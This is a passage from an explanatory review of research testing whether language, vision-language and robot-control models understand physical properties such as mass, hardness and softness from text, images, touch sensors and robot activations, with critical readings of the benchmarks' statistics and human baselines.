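The second experiment also included 119 concrete words, which are closer to words like "brick" and "sponge". On these, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, compared with 0.92 for people. This gap is smaller than the one for abstract words but still large, although Chlapanis and colleagues treat concrete words as the easy case and say that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

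Listing measures what comes to mind first, and a model that doesn't mention a property may still know about it. Someone who answers "brick" with "wall, house, red, builder" still knows that bricks are heavy. Training probably affects which properties a model mentions. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models without the additional training that turns them into assistants were moderately closer to people, though these models needed example answers, which may have influenced what they listed.

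The researchers also searched two of the Gemma models for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a particular kind of content. In the 4-billion-parameter model, whose sensory ratings were unrelated to people's, they found a feature whose activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.58. It responded mainly to food, so it does not represent touch or taste in general. They chose it from many candidates because it matched the ratings well, so the correlation would be weaker on new words. Still, the feature suggests that even this small model had some sensory information that its ratings did not reflect.

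## Judging physical properties from images

A photo shows a model one particular object, unlike the names in VEC. It also gives the model more chances to make a mistake, because the model has to recognise the object, infer its material and size, and use these to estimate the property. If the model recognises something with a standard weight, such as a tennis ball, it may be able to skip inferring the material and size.

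### From a photo to a weight

An object's mass is its volume multiplied by its density. Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026), in *PhysQuantAgent*, give an example in which a VLM estimates the mass of some kitchen tongs. The model assumed that they were 25 to 30 cm long, because tongs usually are. It treated the two handles as bars 20 cm long, 1.5 cm wide and 0.8 cm thick, which gives

2 × 20 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 48 cm³

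and guessed another 30 to 40 cm³ for the two heads. It then settled on a total of 100 cm³, a little more than these parts add up to, and a density of 1.2 g/cm³, which is reasonable for nylon or silicone:

100 cm³ × 1.2 g/cm³ = 120 g

Mistaking the material could cause a large error in the estimated mass. Steel has a density of about 7.8 g/cm³, so steel tongs of the same volume (100 cm³) would weigh about 780 g.

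An error in length also matters more than one might expect. If the proportions stay the same, an object that is twice as long is also twice as wide and twice as thick, so

estimated mass / true mass = (estimated length / true length)³

A length that is 10% too high makes the mass 33% too high, and a length that is 20% too high makes it 73% too high. For the tongs, 30 cm is 20% more than 25 cm. If 120 g is right for a 30 cm pair, a 25 cm pair with the same proportions weighs only 69 g. (In practice, short and long tongs may be equally thick, which would make the difference smaller.)

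A single photo often leaves an object's length uncertain, because a small object close to the camera can fill as much of the picture as a large one further away. The model then has to estimate length from familiar things nearby or from how big such objects usually are. The photo also doesn't show how thick the walls of a closed container are, or what is inside.

### Training a model on people's judgments

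Gao, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation*, made an early attempt to teach a VLM these judgments. They built PhysObjects, a dataset of household object pictures labeled for eight properties: mass, fragility, deformability (how easily something changes shape without breaking), material, transparency, what a container holds, whether it can carry liquid, and whether it is sealed. They used two more, density and liquid capacity, only for testing. They left out friction because it is hard to judge without touching the object. The dataset does not cover temperature or hardness, though deformability is related to hardness.

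For mass, fragility and deformability, online workers chose which of two objects had more of the property, or answered "equal" or "unclear". Across all the properties, 573 workers supplied 39,600 labels. Another 417,000 came from simple rules, such as labeling everything in a heavy category as heavier than everything in a light one. Nobody weighed the objects, so a model's score measures how well it agrees with people who also had only pictures.

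Gao and colleagues used these labels to fine-tune InstructBLIP, a VLM from the same family as BLIP. The model looks at one object at a time and answers a yes/no question about the property. Its score for the object is

*s* = *P*(yes) / *P*(no)

and the probability that object 1 has more of the property than object 2 is

*P*(1 beats 2) = *s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry model that Xu used, with *s* in place of e^*s*. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 when asked whether a frying pan is heavy, and the reverse for a mug. The scores are then 4 and 0.25, and the probability that the pan is heavier is 4/(4 + 0.25), or about 94%. Training adjusts the model to make these probabilities fit the workers' choices. The model was given only the part of the picture with the object in it, whereas the workers could judge size more easily because they saw the whole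 picture.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the workers' labels. The text-only model was a language model given each object's category name and some solved examples, but no pictures.

| Property | Text only | InstructBLIP | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 73.3 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Fragility | 64.9 | 78.4 | 94.6 |
| Deformability | 62.8 | 67.4 | 93.0 |
| Material | 73.9 | 67.1 | 84.6 |
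| Density (not in training) | – | 54.2 | 70.3 |

Before fine-tuning, InstructBLIP did worse at judging mass and material from a picture than the language model did from a name. After fine-tuning, it did better on both, but its lead on mass is small. All the published mass scores correspond to whole numbers out of 45, so the test probably had only 45 pairs. In that case, the fine-tuned model got 36 right and the text-only model 33, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lead on deformability is much larger and harder to explain by chance.

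None of the test objects appeared in the training data, but Gao and colleagues split the data so that most object categories appeared in both the training and test sets. The results show that the model could judge a new mug after training on other mugs, which is easier than judging an unfamiliar kind of object. The gain on density is better evidence that the model learned something more general, although a model that has learned about mass and material already has much of what it needs to judge density.

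The fine-tuned VLM also improved a robot's plans. GPT-4 wrote the plans and could query the VLM about the objects in view. In 51 tasks, a human judge accepted 33.3% of the plans GPT-4 wrote without a VLM, 56.9% with the original InstructBLIP and 88.2% with the fine-tuned version. On a real robot arm, with tasks such as moving the three heaviest objects aside, success rose from 4 in 10 to 9 in 10. Gao and colleagues made sure the arm carried out each movement correctly, so these figures measure only the quality of the plans. However, because the VLM was trained on comparisons, it couldn't determine whether an object was too heavy for the robot to lift.

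### Estimates checked against a scale

A robot that has to choose its grip before touching an object needs an estimate in grams. Yokomizo and colleagues tested this on about 300 videos of everyday objects, most of which they had weighed on a scale accurate to 0.3 g. The objects ranged from about 1 g to 5 kg, with a median of 80 g. If *m* is the true mass and *m̂* the estimate, the score is

min(*m*/*m̂*, *m̂*/*m*)

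so a perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate of half or double the true mass scores 0.5. They also tried three visual aids: a box drawn around the object, its width and height as measured with a phone's laser depth sensor, and pictures of the object cut open, which an image generator made up from the photo.

| Visual aid | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 | 0.778 |
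| Box around the object | 0.747 | 0.806 |
| Measured width and height | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| Generated cross-sections | 0.738 | 0.796 |

A score of 0.778 on an 80 g object corresponds to an estimate of about 62 g or 103 g. Yokomizo and colleagues found that recent VLMs did better than NeRF2Physics, an older method that first reconstructs the object in 3D. They did not test people, so the scores don't show whether the models are worse than a person watching the same videos.

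Every aid helped, but switching from Gemini 2.5 to 3.1 helped more than any of them. The measurements were the most useful aid for Gemini 2.5, as one would expect, since errors in length are cubed when calculating volume. For Gemini 3.1 they added only 0.011, less than a plain box did, though the box gives no sizes. Perhaps the newer model could already estimate the sizes of familiar objects well, or recalled their typical weights without working out a volume. The measurements were also sometimes wrong, because the laser can pass through glass and make a transparent object seem larger. Differences of one or two hundredths on 300 videos could also be partly due to chance.

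Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PhysCaP*, report estimates that seem much worse. They had a VLM estimate the masses of five objects, from 13 g to 963 g, and then also gave it the object's name, the raw torques (turning forces) in the joints of a robot arm holding the object, or both.

| Information given to the VLM | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Photo | 151.5 g |
| Photo and joint torques | 193.0 g |
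| Photo and name | 217.4 g |
| Photo, joint torques and name | 134.5 g |

None of the additions reduced the error significantly. A physics formula applied to the same kind of torque readings had a mean error of only 38.1 g. Lin and colleagues conclude that the VLM has difficulty turning physical measurements into accurate quantities. But the formula also uses the arm's geometry, because the same object produces different torques when the arm is stretched out or folded. A person given only the photo, the name and the raw torques would probably struggle too.

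The photo-only result comes from 755 estimates of only five objects. Repeating the question shows how consistently the model misjudges these objects, but gives little evidence of how it would do on others. The model greatly overestimated the mass of one object, an empty drinks can. A full can of that size holds about 355 g of drink. If the model took the can to be full every time, this one object would add about 71 g to the average error, nearly half of the total. The study shows that a model can badly misjudge a can's mass from a photo, but its sample is too small to expect an error of 150 g for household objects in general.

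The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. An estimate 20% too low for the 963 g object would be off by 193 g but would still score 0.8 on Yokomizo and colleagues' measure, slightly above Gemini 3.1's unaided average.

### Materials, stiffness and temperature

Two larger tests cover more properties. The first, *PhysBench*, has 10,002 four-option questions about images and videos. Chow, Mao and colleagues (2025) used it to test 75 VLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. On questions about object properties, which include mass, density and elasticity, people scored 97.1%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored about 57%. These models are now several generations old, and the gap may have narrowed considerably.

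To save money, Chow and colleagues shrank the images for three of the four Claude models to 128 × 128 pixels, although most of the originals were more than 1,000 pixels across. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 46.5% on object properties is therefore a poor guide to its ability.

PhysBench also includes questions about temperature, but groups them in a category with lighting and camera viewpoint. GPT-4o scored 30.2% on this category and people scored 94.9%, but these scores don't measure performance on temperature alone. Temperature is also hard to test with images, because a pan at 20 °C and the same pan at 150 °C can look identical. A fair question has to include a visible cue such as steam, so a correct answer may show only that the model associates steam with heat.

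To find out why models failed, Chow and colleagues asked three of them to explain their answers to 500 questions, and had experts classify the mistakes. Of GPT-4o's mistakes, 37% were errors of perception and 34% came from missing knowledge. However, a model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at its answer.

They also conclude that physical understanding does not improve with model size. One of their examples is VILA-1.5, whose overall score fell slightly between the 3-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions. But the 13-billion-parameter version did better than both, and VILA-1.5's score on object properties rose with each increase in size, from 32.4% to 33.4% to 40.5%. LLaVA-1.5 and PLLaVA also gained two or three points on object properties between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. These results suggest that size helps a little with the properties that matter here.

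In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1. They placed 3D scans of everyday objects in scans of real places, simulated how the objects fall and collide, and generated 141,000 four-option questions about the results. Of the 66 models, 56 were VLMs that could answer questions. The other ten process images without language and did a separate task.

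On average, the VLMs identified materials correctly 42.6% of the time. Their average scores on mass, density, stiffness and how far an object bulges sideways when squeezed ranged from 23.6% to 34.0%, where guessing would score 25%. Cavada and colleagues suggest that identifying a material is easier because it resembles the image classification that models are often trained on. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 did best overall, but had similar strengths and weaknesses to the other models.

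Among the 54 open models, those that were better in general were only slightly better at physical properties. The strongest group scored 13 points higher than the weakest on materials and their properties, and 16 points higher on mechanics, which covers motion and collisions. On the other kinds of question, such as spatial reasoning, the difference was 20 to 50 points.

The results on model size are mixed. The best open model, InternVL2.5 with 78 billion parameters, was one of the largest and scored close to the commercial models. But the largest models from each developer averaged 31.2% on materials and their properties, while the strongest group reached about 40%. This is weak evidence against a benefit from size, because some developers' largest models had only 2 billion parameters.

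Cavada and colleagues also covered up the object each question was about. Of the 31 models tested this way, 12 scored higher with the object hidden, and most of these had more than 13 billion parameters. The 12 models may have been answering from the name in the question, since "board game" already suggests a plausible mass.

Scores near chance would be more worrying if we knew that people could answer the questions, but Cavada and colleagues did not test human participants. Some of the questions may be impossible to answer by looking. The simulation uses about three versions of each object, with different physical properties, and two versions of a toy that differ only in density would look the same in a still picture.

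The reference values are uncertain too. GPT-5 estimated each object's density and stiffness from four views, and the researchers checked its estimates by hand. When they compared 20 objects with manufacturers' data, the masses were off by 15% on average and the volumes by 36%. Since mass is density times volume, some of the densities must be wrong in the direction that offsets the volume errors. A model could therefore lose points for giving the true density.

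Models did better in scenes with soft objects than with stiff ones. Cavada and colleagues explain that a soft object visibly changes shape when something hits it, while a stiff object and a very stiff one look alike unless the force is large. Stiffness is a different property from the hardness in VEC, which depends on which material scratches which. A steel spring and a steel block resist scratching about equally well, but only the spring squashes easily.

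### Quantities that stay the same when they look different

When someone pours juice from a wide glass into a narrow one, the level rises but the amount of juice stays the same. Psychologists have long tested whether children understand this principle, which they call conservation. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, tested 112 VLMs on the conservation of number, length, size and volume. They did not test mass, but pouring doesn't change the juice's weight either, so a model that gets the amount wrong would probably get the weight wrong too.

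Researchers filmed 192 short videos in which a quantity stays the same, for example when someone flattens a piece of playdough, and matched each with a video in which the quantity really changes. Models were given 3 to 16 frames from each video and chose between "the same" and two kinds of difference, so guessing would get 33.3%. They scored between about 20% and 69%. Six people answered a sample of the questions and got 98.35% right.

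Most models were strongly biased toward answering "the same". They typically got 40% to 80% right when the quantity stayed the same and 10% to 40% right when it changed. Models that did better on one kind of video tended to do worse on the other.

Luo and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model got both videos in a pair right. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so more than 33.3% of the time, which Luo and colleagues treat as chance. But random guessing would get both right only one time in nine, or 11%, so more than three models may have done better than chance. Still, 82 of the 112 models scored below 10%, as one would expect from models that answer "the same" almost regardless of the video.

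The models' preference for answering "the same" seems to come largely from the text. When Luo and colleagues replaced the frames with blank white images, models gave this answer between about 72% and 86% of the time, depending on the kind of item. With real frames, they gave it only about 60% of the time on items where it was correct. The pictures changed the models' answers, but often away from the correct one.

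Neither giving the models more frames nor asking them to reason step by step reliably helped. The researchers also examined the internal activity of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. The model was more confident and gave more weight to the first frame when it wrongly answered "the same" than when it correctly reported a change. It may have based its wrong answers on how things looked at the start.

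Among models with 1 billion to 76 billion parameters, size explained only 2% of the variation in scores when the quantity stayed the same and 24% when it changed, so larger models were somewhat better at noticing a real change. The three best models are all from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

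## Properties revealed only by handling: touch sensors and robots

Zeng and colleagues built TouchBench to test how VLMs handle questions about properties a camera can't capture, and whether touch-sensor readings help. Other researchers have trained models directly on touch data, and Xu has examined whether models that control robots account for an object's weight when lifting it.

### The same question with the answer in view and out of sight

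For TouchBench, five people wore a head-mounted camera and a sensor glove on the right hand while they handled everyday objects. The glove has 132 pressure sensors on the fingertips and palm and five sensors that measure how far the fingers bend, and it records from all of them about 98 times a second. In the 900 short clips, people lift bottles, squeeze balls and pillows, feel real and fake fruit, and test how tight caps are, among other tasks. Some questions are about a single clip, but most require the model to compare two, for example to pick the bottle that holds more liquid.

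A model that picks the emptier bottle may have had no way to tell how full the bottles were, or it may have had the information and failed to use it. To separate these explanations, Zeng and colleagues asked the same question about transparent bottles (Tier A) and opaque ones (Tier B). A model that does well with transparent bottles must understand the question and be able to compare fill levels. If it does no better than chance with opaque ones, it probably can't perceive the level, since the task is otherwise the same.

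Across the whole benchmark, only 5 of the 12 kinds of question exist in both versions, and the other 7 are only about hidden properties. One of the researchers decided which properties count as visible. After a later check, some semi-transparent amber bottles were moved to the hidden group because nobody could see the liquid in them.

The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each of four VLMs got right, where chance is 50%. "Readings" are the glove data, which the models received as text.

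| Model | Visible: video | Hidden: video | Hidden: video and readings | Hidden: readings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 70.6 | 50.0 | 53.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 74.3 | 49.8 | 62.3 | 69.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.6 | 50.8 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.1 | 48.7 | 68.7 | 71.2 |
| Average | 66.4 | 49.8 | 62.9 | 68.7 |

With video alone, the gap between visible and hidden properties is even larger for the five kinds of question that exist in both versions (66.4% for visible and 45.9% for hidden), so harder subjects in the hidden questions don't explain it.

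The 66.4% is surprisingly low for properties in plain view, and one kind of question explains much of this. When asked which of two surfaces is more like a mesh than a solid board, all four models usually picked the board and were right only 14% to 36% of the time. Zeng and colleagues checked ten of these pairs and found nothing wrong with the official answers. If every pair counts equally, leaving out this question raises the models' average on visible properties from 64% to about 78%. The two Claude models also received each clip as two sheets of small pictures, which may have lost some detail.

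With no other information to use, the models that scored near 50% seem to have relied partly on the order of the clips rather than guessing at random. The second clip was correct for about half of the hidden pairs, but three of the models chose it 71% to 82% of the time, and the fourth chose it 55% of the time. When Zeng and colleagues reversed the clips, the models picked the same clip again for only 32% to 49% of the pairs. The language models in Lehmann and colleagues' study relied on the order of names in a similar way.

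### Touch readings written as text

Zeng and colleagues reduced the glove data for each clip to 34 numbers, such as the peak force, the area of contact and the strength of vibrations. They put these in the prompt as a line of text, without training the models to read them. Adding the line raised the average on hidden properties from 49.8% to 62.9%.

The models did better still without the video, averaging 68.7%. It is unclear why the video lowered their scores, but it may have distracted them, since it contained little or no evidence about the property. To check that the models were using the readings, the researchers replaced each clip's readings with another clip's, and Qwen's score without video fell from about 70% to 50%.

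The benefit varied a lot between tasks. Given only the readings, all four models picked the fuller of two bottles 84% to 88% of the time. They were near chance at telling whether a phone was vibrating, because a glove that takes 98 readings a second can't capture vibrations faster than 49 per second.

The readings hardly helped with questions about a single clip, where the average on hidden properties rose only from 50.2% to 51.1%. The readings are in the sensor's own units, so a model can use them to compare how hard two balls pushed back, but unlike a person who has squeezed many balls, it has no standard for how hard a firm one should push.

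Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on clips from four of the five participants and tested it on clips from the fifth, repeating this for each participant. With video alone, it reached 67.4% on hidden properties, although the video was supposed to give no direct evidence of them. They suspect the model learned visual proxies, meaning visible details that happen to go with the hidden property. In one task, the model has to tell how many elastic bands someone is stretching. The bands are too close together to count, but a thicker bundle suggests more of them. Using only the frames, a checker found that 16 of 20 such pairs seemed possible to judge, and got 13 of those right.

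The model may also have learned to recognise particular objects, such as the fake apple. Counting every pair equally, it scored 70.2% on hidden properties in the main test and 64.1% in a smaller test with new objects and a new person. Recognising the apple would be a shortcut, but some visual cues are good evidence of hidden properties. For example, you can often tell that a suitcase is heavy by watching someone lift it.

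Adding touch readings to the video raised the fine-tuned model's score on hidden properties from 67.4% to 73.1%. The model gained 30 points on how inflated a ball is and 16 on how full a bottle is. But the average gain ranged from zero to 12 points depending on which person's clips were in the test, so five people are too few to say how much touch would help in general.

### Missing information and missing concepts

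A score of 49.8% on hidden properties is very weak evidence of whether a model understands weight or softness, since a person with only the video would have to guess too. A person could say they were guessing, but the prompt told the models to reply with only a letter, so the test can't show whether the models would have recognised that they didn't know.

The results with text readings are better evidence about the models' concepts, and they are fairly encouraging. To find the fuller bottle from a line of numbers, a model has to connect fullness with weight, and weight with pressure on the fingers. The models were not trained on this glove, so they must have made these connections from what they had already learned.

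A simpler explanation is that the models picked the clip with the larger numbers. This would work for finding fuller bottles and firmer balls, but not softer pillows. The models scored only 48% to 58% on pillows from the readings alone, which fits this explanation, though there were just 59 pillow pairs. Asking for the emptier bottle as well as the fuller one would be an easy test.

### Models trained on touch data

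Sensor readings can be put in a prompt without further training the model, but it is more common to train a model to connect touch data with words such as "soft". Much of this work uses sensors like the GelSight, a soft gel pad with a camera behind it. When the pad presses against an object, the camera films the gel changing shape. The video shows the object's texture and how far its surface gives, and researchers can process it with software designed for ordinary pictures.

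In *Octopi*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) recorded 74 everyday objects with a GelSight sensor. Three people handled the objects and rated them soft, moderately hard or hard by how easily they gave under pressure. This rating is closer to what people feel than the mineral scale behind VEC's hardness questions. The researchers adapted CLIP's image encoder to process the touch videos and fed its output into Vicuna, the chat model that Li and colleagues had also tested.

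The larger version of Octopi, with 13 billion parameters, judged the hardness of unseen objects correctly 73.7% of the time, where chance is 33.3%, but the test had only seven objects. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 38, so the model probably got 28 recordings right. The adapted encoder got 33 right with a simple classifier attached, which suggests that the language model did not help to judge hardness itself.

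The language model is more useful for working out what hardness implies. Yu and colleagues mounted two GelSight sensors on a robot arm and used Octopi to pick the riper of two avocados. Prompted for how to tell, Octopi output that a ripe avocado is moderately hard and an unripe one is hard, which it had presumably learned from text. It then picked the riper avocado in 63 of 100 pairs, only slightly better than guessing, and all the pairs came from the same ten avocados. The weak point seems to have been touch, since Octopi classified the hardness of single avocados correctly only 57.5% of the time. Gao and colleagues' vision-language model, trained on people's judgments of pictures, scored 37.5%, close to chance, though its training may have used different definitions of the properties.

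*Demonstrating the Octopi-1.5 Visual-Tactile-Language Model* (Yu, Lin and Soh, 2025) describes a successor that did much better with familiar objects than with new ones. Octopi-1.5 can search a database for the touch recordings most similar to the current one and add the names and descriptions of the recorded objects to its own description. In preliminary tests, it scored 100% when sorting familiar balls and 93% when sorting familiar fruits. It scored 43% on a hairbrush's handle, its bristles and a microfibre cloth, which were all new to it. When an object is familiar, such as a tennis ball, the model may only need to recognise it and retrieve a stored description of its hardness.

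Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Visuo-Tactile Video Understanding for Embodied Interaction*, recorded 100 objects with three kinds of touch sensor. Their model, VTV-LLM, judged hardness on a three-level scale and was right 73.9% of the time on new objects. GPT-4o scored 34.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.2% on the same recordings.

GPT-4o may know more about hardness than these low scores suggest. Videos of a deforming gel pad were probably very rare in its training, so it had little chance of working out what they showed. In the full dataset, 39% of the objects are in the hardest group. If the test had a similar mix, a model that always answered "extremely hard" would have beaten both GPT-4o and Gemini.

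Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Touch-R1*, used four kinds of sensor and tested models on 200 unseen objects. They report that their model got hardness right 76.8% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the larger Octopi and 48.2% for GPT-4o. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they give Touch-R1's hardness accuracy as 62.4%, and they do not explain the difference. If the lower figure is the right one to compare, Touch-R1's lead over Octopi is only about 4 points. Octopi's fall from 73.7% to 58.1% also shows how much these scores depend on the test, since its original training used only one of the four sensors.

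A model may also ignore the touch data and answer from a photo or the type of object. This happened in one experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who trained a model on 20 hours of glove recordings, using a learned encoder instead of text. The model scored 67.4% whether it received the right glove data, data from another clip or none.

Lai and colleagues try to prevent this during training by replacing part of the touch data with noise and rewarding the model if its output changes. The quantity that training increases is

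*G* = mean *D*( *P*(next word | real touch data) ‖ *P*(next word | partly noisy touch data) )

where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. A model that ignores touch has *G* = 0. The abstract describes a reward only for cases where real touch data make the answer more accurate, but this formula rewards any change, including a change for the worse. The model has to learn from the other rewards which answers are correct.

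Temperature hardly features in this work, though Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Omni*, trained a single model on eight kinds of sensor data, including touch and thermal images. Touch research with language models also covers more than the properties of objects. In *HapticLLaMA*, Hu, Hershcovich and Seifi (2025) taught a model to describe vibrations in words.

All the hardness tests above supply touch data along with the question, so they can't show whether learning from touch would also help a model compare the hardness of a toaster and a wooden spoon when given only their names.

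### Reading mass from a robot model's activations

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model trained further to output robot movements. It receives camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the mug" and produces commands for the robot's arm and gripper. VLAs learn from recordings of robots handling real objects, so one might expect them to encode more information about weight than models trained only on text and images.

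Xu tested seven VLAs using linear probes. While a model processes an image and an instruction, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a property from these numbers, without changing the model. To compare the masses of objects *i* and *j*, Xu's probe calculates

*h* = *w* · (*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ) + *b*

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the activations for the two objects, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. If *h* is positive, the probe predicts that *i* is heavier. Suppose the activations are just (3, 1) for a pan and (1, 2) for a mug, with *w* = (1, −0.5) and *b* = 0. Then *h* = 1 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 2.5, so the probe picks the pan. Xu set *w* and *b* using some of the objects and tested the probe on others.

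If the probe does better than chance on new objects, the activations contain information related to mass in a form that is easy to read. That information could be indirect, such as information about size, because heavy things tend to be large. A poor result doesn't prove the information is missing, since the model may store it in a more complicated form.

Xu probed the activations for different parts of the input and output separately, such as the camera images and the words that name the object. Activations for those words gave the best results for most properties. Using them, the probes correctly ordered pairs of objects by mass about 69% of the time, averaged over the models, which is 19 points above chance. Accuracy was 41 points above chance for the object's category and 37 for its material, and mass ranked eleventh of the twelve properties.

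The comparison with category and material is not entirely fair. The mass test has two possible answers, so even a perfect probe would score only 50 points above chance, while a perfect probe choosing among ten categories would score 90 points above. Price and how strongly people associate an object with sound are better comparisons because Xu also tested them in pairs. The probes for these properties scored 30 and 31 points above chance, which is still better than the probe for mass.

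Part of this difference may come from the labels. Nobody weighed the objects in the recordings. GPT-4.1 supplied the labels from the objects' names, and it was less accurate on mass than on sound. When a label is wrong, a probe that predicts the true property is marked wrong. The results therefore measure how well a robot model's activations match GPT-4.1's estimates for typical objects.

To see what robot training had changed, Xu also probed the vision-language models that the VLAs were made from. After robot training, 11 of the 12 properties were less readable from the words naming the object. Readability fell by 8 points for mass and 10 for fragility, which were among the largest drops. But mass became 8 points more readable from the main camera's images, so these results do not show that robot training simply erased knowledge of weight. The changes are uncertain because the probes' test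 sets contained only 40 objects from one collection of robot recordings and 15 from another. Xu's representational similarity analysis found no sign that robot training made the activations for objects of similar mass more alike.

### Lifting a container that is heavier than usual

A probe can find information in a model but can't show whether the model uses it. Xu therefore tested six of the VLAs in LIBERO, a simulated environment with household objects, by making familiar containers heavier and signalling the change.

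For sealed containers, the instruction indicated the extra weight. The original instruction was to pick up "the milk", which weighed 31.7 g, about as much as an empty carton. In the heavy version, the instruction was to pick up "the full carton of milk", which weighed 308.9 g. Two control versions used the phrases "the carton of milk" and "the empty carton of milk" without changing the weight. For open mugs and bowls, the instruction stayed the same, but the camera images showed coffee or soup inside and the simulator added its weight.

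All six models failed more often with the heavier objects. With the sealed containers, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 71% to 12% and OpenVLA's from 81% to 49%. Most of this drop came from rewording the instruction rather than from the added weight. Success rates fell nearly as much when the instruction was reworded but the carton stayed as light as before (the "empty" version), and making the carton heavier lowered them by at most another 8 points. With visible contents, π0-FAST's success rate fell from 93% to 74%. Xu did not test visible but weightless coffee, so it's unclear how much the new appearance contributed.

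Xu then checked whether the models lifted the heavier objects differently. People do this before they feel the weight, as Buckingham and Goodale's experiment with hidden cubes showed, and they tend to lift heavier things more slowly. Xu took the ten commands that each model gave right after the robot grasped the object, and calculated

*R* = *d*(original, changed) / ½[*d*(original, original) + *d*(changed, changed)]

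where *d* is the average difference between the commands in two attempts. An *R* of 1 means that the commands for the original and changed versions differed no more than the commands in repeated attempts at the same version.

In the vertical part of the movement, most values of *R* were between 0.97 and 1.07, so most models lifted the heavier object much as they had lifted the lighter one. The exceptions were SmolVLA, π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA. SmolVLA lifted more slowly whether the instruction mentioned a full carton or an empty one, so it was reacting to the new wording. π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA lifted mugs and bowls faster when something was visible inside.

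This is good evidence that the models did not use the cues to anticipate weight, but it is less clear whether they needed to. A robot arm that can easily carry a kilogram may not need to slow down for a carton of milk, and VLA-JEPA's success rate fell by less than 10 points with either kind of cue, although it lifted no more carefully. A heavier or more fragile load would be a stricter test.

Xu suggests that the training data are part of the cause, because demonstrations mainly record whether a task succeeds, and one way of lifting works for many objects. LIBERO's training data were even less suited to learning about contents, because the simulator gives every object the same density. During training, a carton's weight increased with its size and did not depend on whether it was full.

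## How human performance is measured and what it can show

In Xu's simulator, most of the robot models did not lift full cartons more carefully, but no people did the same task for comparison. To claim that models perform worse than people, a researcher also has to test people, on items that have a right answer. Only some of the benchmarks do this, with a few volunteers.

### Who took the tests

| Test | People | Source of the right answers | Agreement | Human result |
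|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEC | 3 volunteers, 100 items per concept | Scales and reference tables for the embodied concepts | Kappa above 0.7, but 0.52 for hardness | 18.5 points above the larger CLIP on embodied concepts |
| PerceptualQA | 7 graduate students, 100 questions each | The question writers | Kappa 0.69 | 86% correct |
| PhysObjects | 573 online workers | The workers | Labels kept only with enough agreement | People set the standard |
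| TouchBench | None | How the clips were recorded | – | – |
| NewtPhys | None | Simulation, with object properties estimated by GPT-5 | – | – |

Li and colleagues drew 100 random items from each of VEC's eight sets, had three volunteers answer them, and compared the volunteers with the best models on these samples. The models came close to the volunteers on visual concepts, and CLIP and DeCLIP beat the volunteers on shape. Li and colleagues suspect that the shape set contains errors because earlier researchers built it automatically. If so, some of the volunteers' shape answers that were marked wrong were correct.

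On embodied concepts, the larger CLIP model scored 18.5 points below the volunteers, contrary to the abstract's claim of human-level understanding. The model averaged 69.5% on the full sets, so if it did about as well on the samples, the volunteers averaged about 88%. Only BLIP's score on mass is close to 88%.

Yang and colleagues had seven graduate students from their university answer 100 PerceptualQA questions each through an online survey, without help from language models. The students took 37 minutes on average, or about 22 seconds per question. Two students answered each question, so the 700 answers cover 350 questions, a quarter of the test. Because the models answered all 1,400, part of any difference between the students' and the models' scores could come from which questions the students got.

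Language may also have affected the comparison. PerceptualQA exists in English and Chinese, and the main model scores are for English. Yang and colleagues describe the students as native speakers but don't name the language. The university is in Beijing, so the students may well have answered in Chinese. The three small Qwen2 models tested on both versions scored 5 to 8.5 points higher on touch in Chinese.

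PhysObjects uses people's judgments as the right answers. Gao and colleagues kept a label only if enough workers agreed on it. This removes careless answers, but it also tends to remove pairs that are hard to judge from a picture, so a model's score on such a dataset covers mostly pairs that people find fairly clear. Suppose that three workers judge each pair independently, each is right 80% of the time, and the researcher keeps only unanimous labels. All three are right on 51.2% of pairs and wrong on 0.8%, so the researcher keeps about half of the pairs, with more than 98% of them labeled correctly. In practice, workers often make the same mistake. If a hollow ornament looks solid, all three will probably misjudge it, and the wrong label will stay in the data.

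TouchBench and NewtPhys have no human scores. Cavada and colleagues list controlled human studies as an important next step for NewtPhys. Zeng and colleagues checked some of TouchBench's labels by answering questions from the video frames alone. The official answers were right for all ten pairs in a control sample about visible materials. But such checks are meant to find faulty labels, and the samples are too small and selective to serve as a human score.

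A researcher testing people on TouchBench would also have to decide what to give them. People would probably do much better holding the bottles than watching the video alone, and the difference would show how much they gain from touch. The researcher could also give them the same 34 glove readings that the models received as text, but most people would probably find these harder to use than the bottles.

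### Cohen's kappa

VEC and PerceptualQA both report how far people agreed, using Cohen's kappa. Two people can agree on many yes/no questions by luck, and kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them picks each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

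Suppose Ann and Ben answer the same 100 questions:

| | Ben answers yes | Ben answers no |
|---|---|---|
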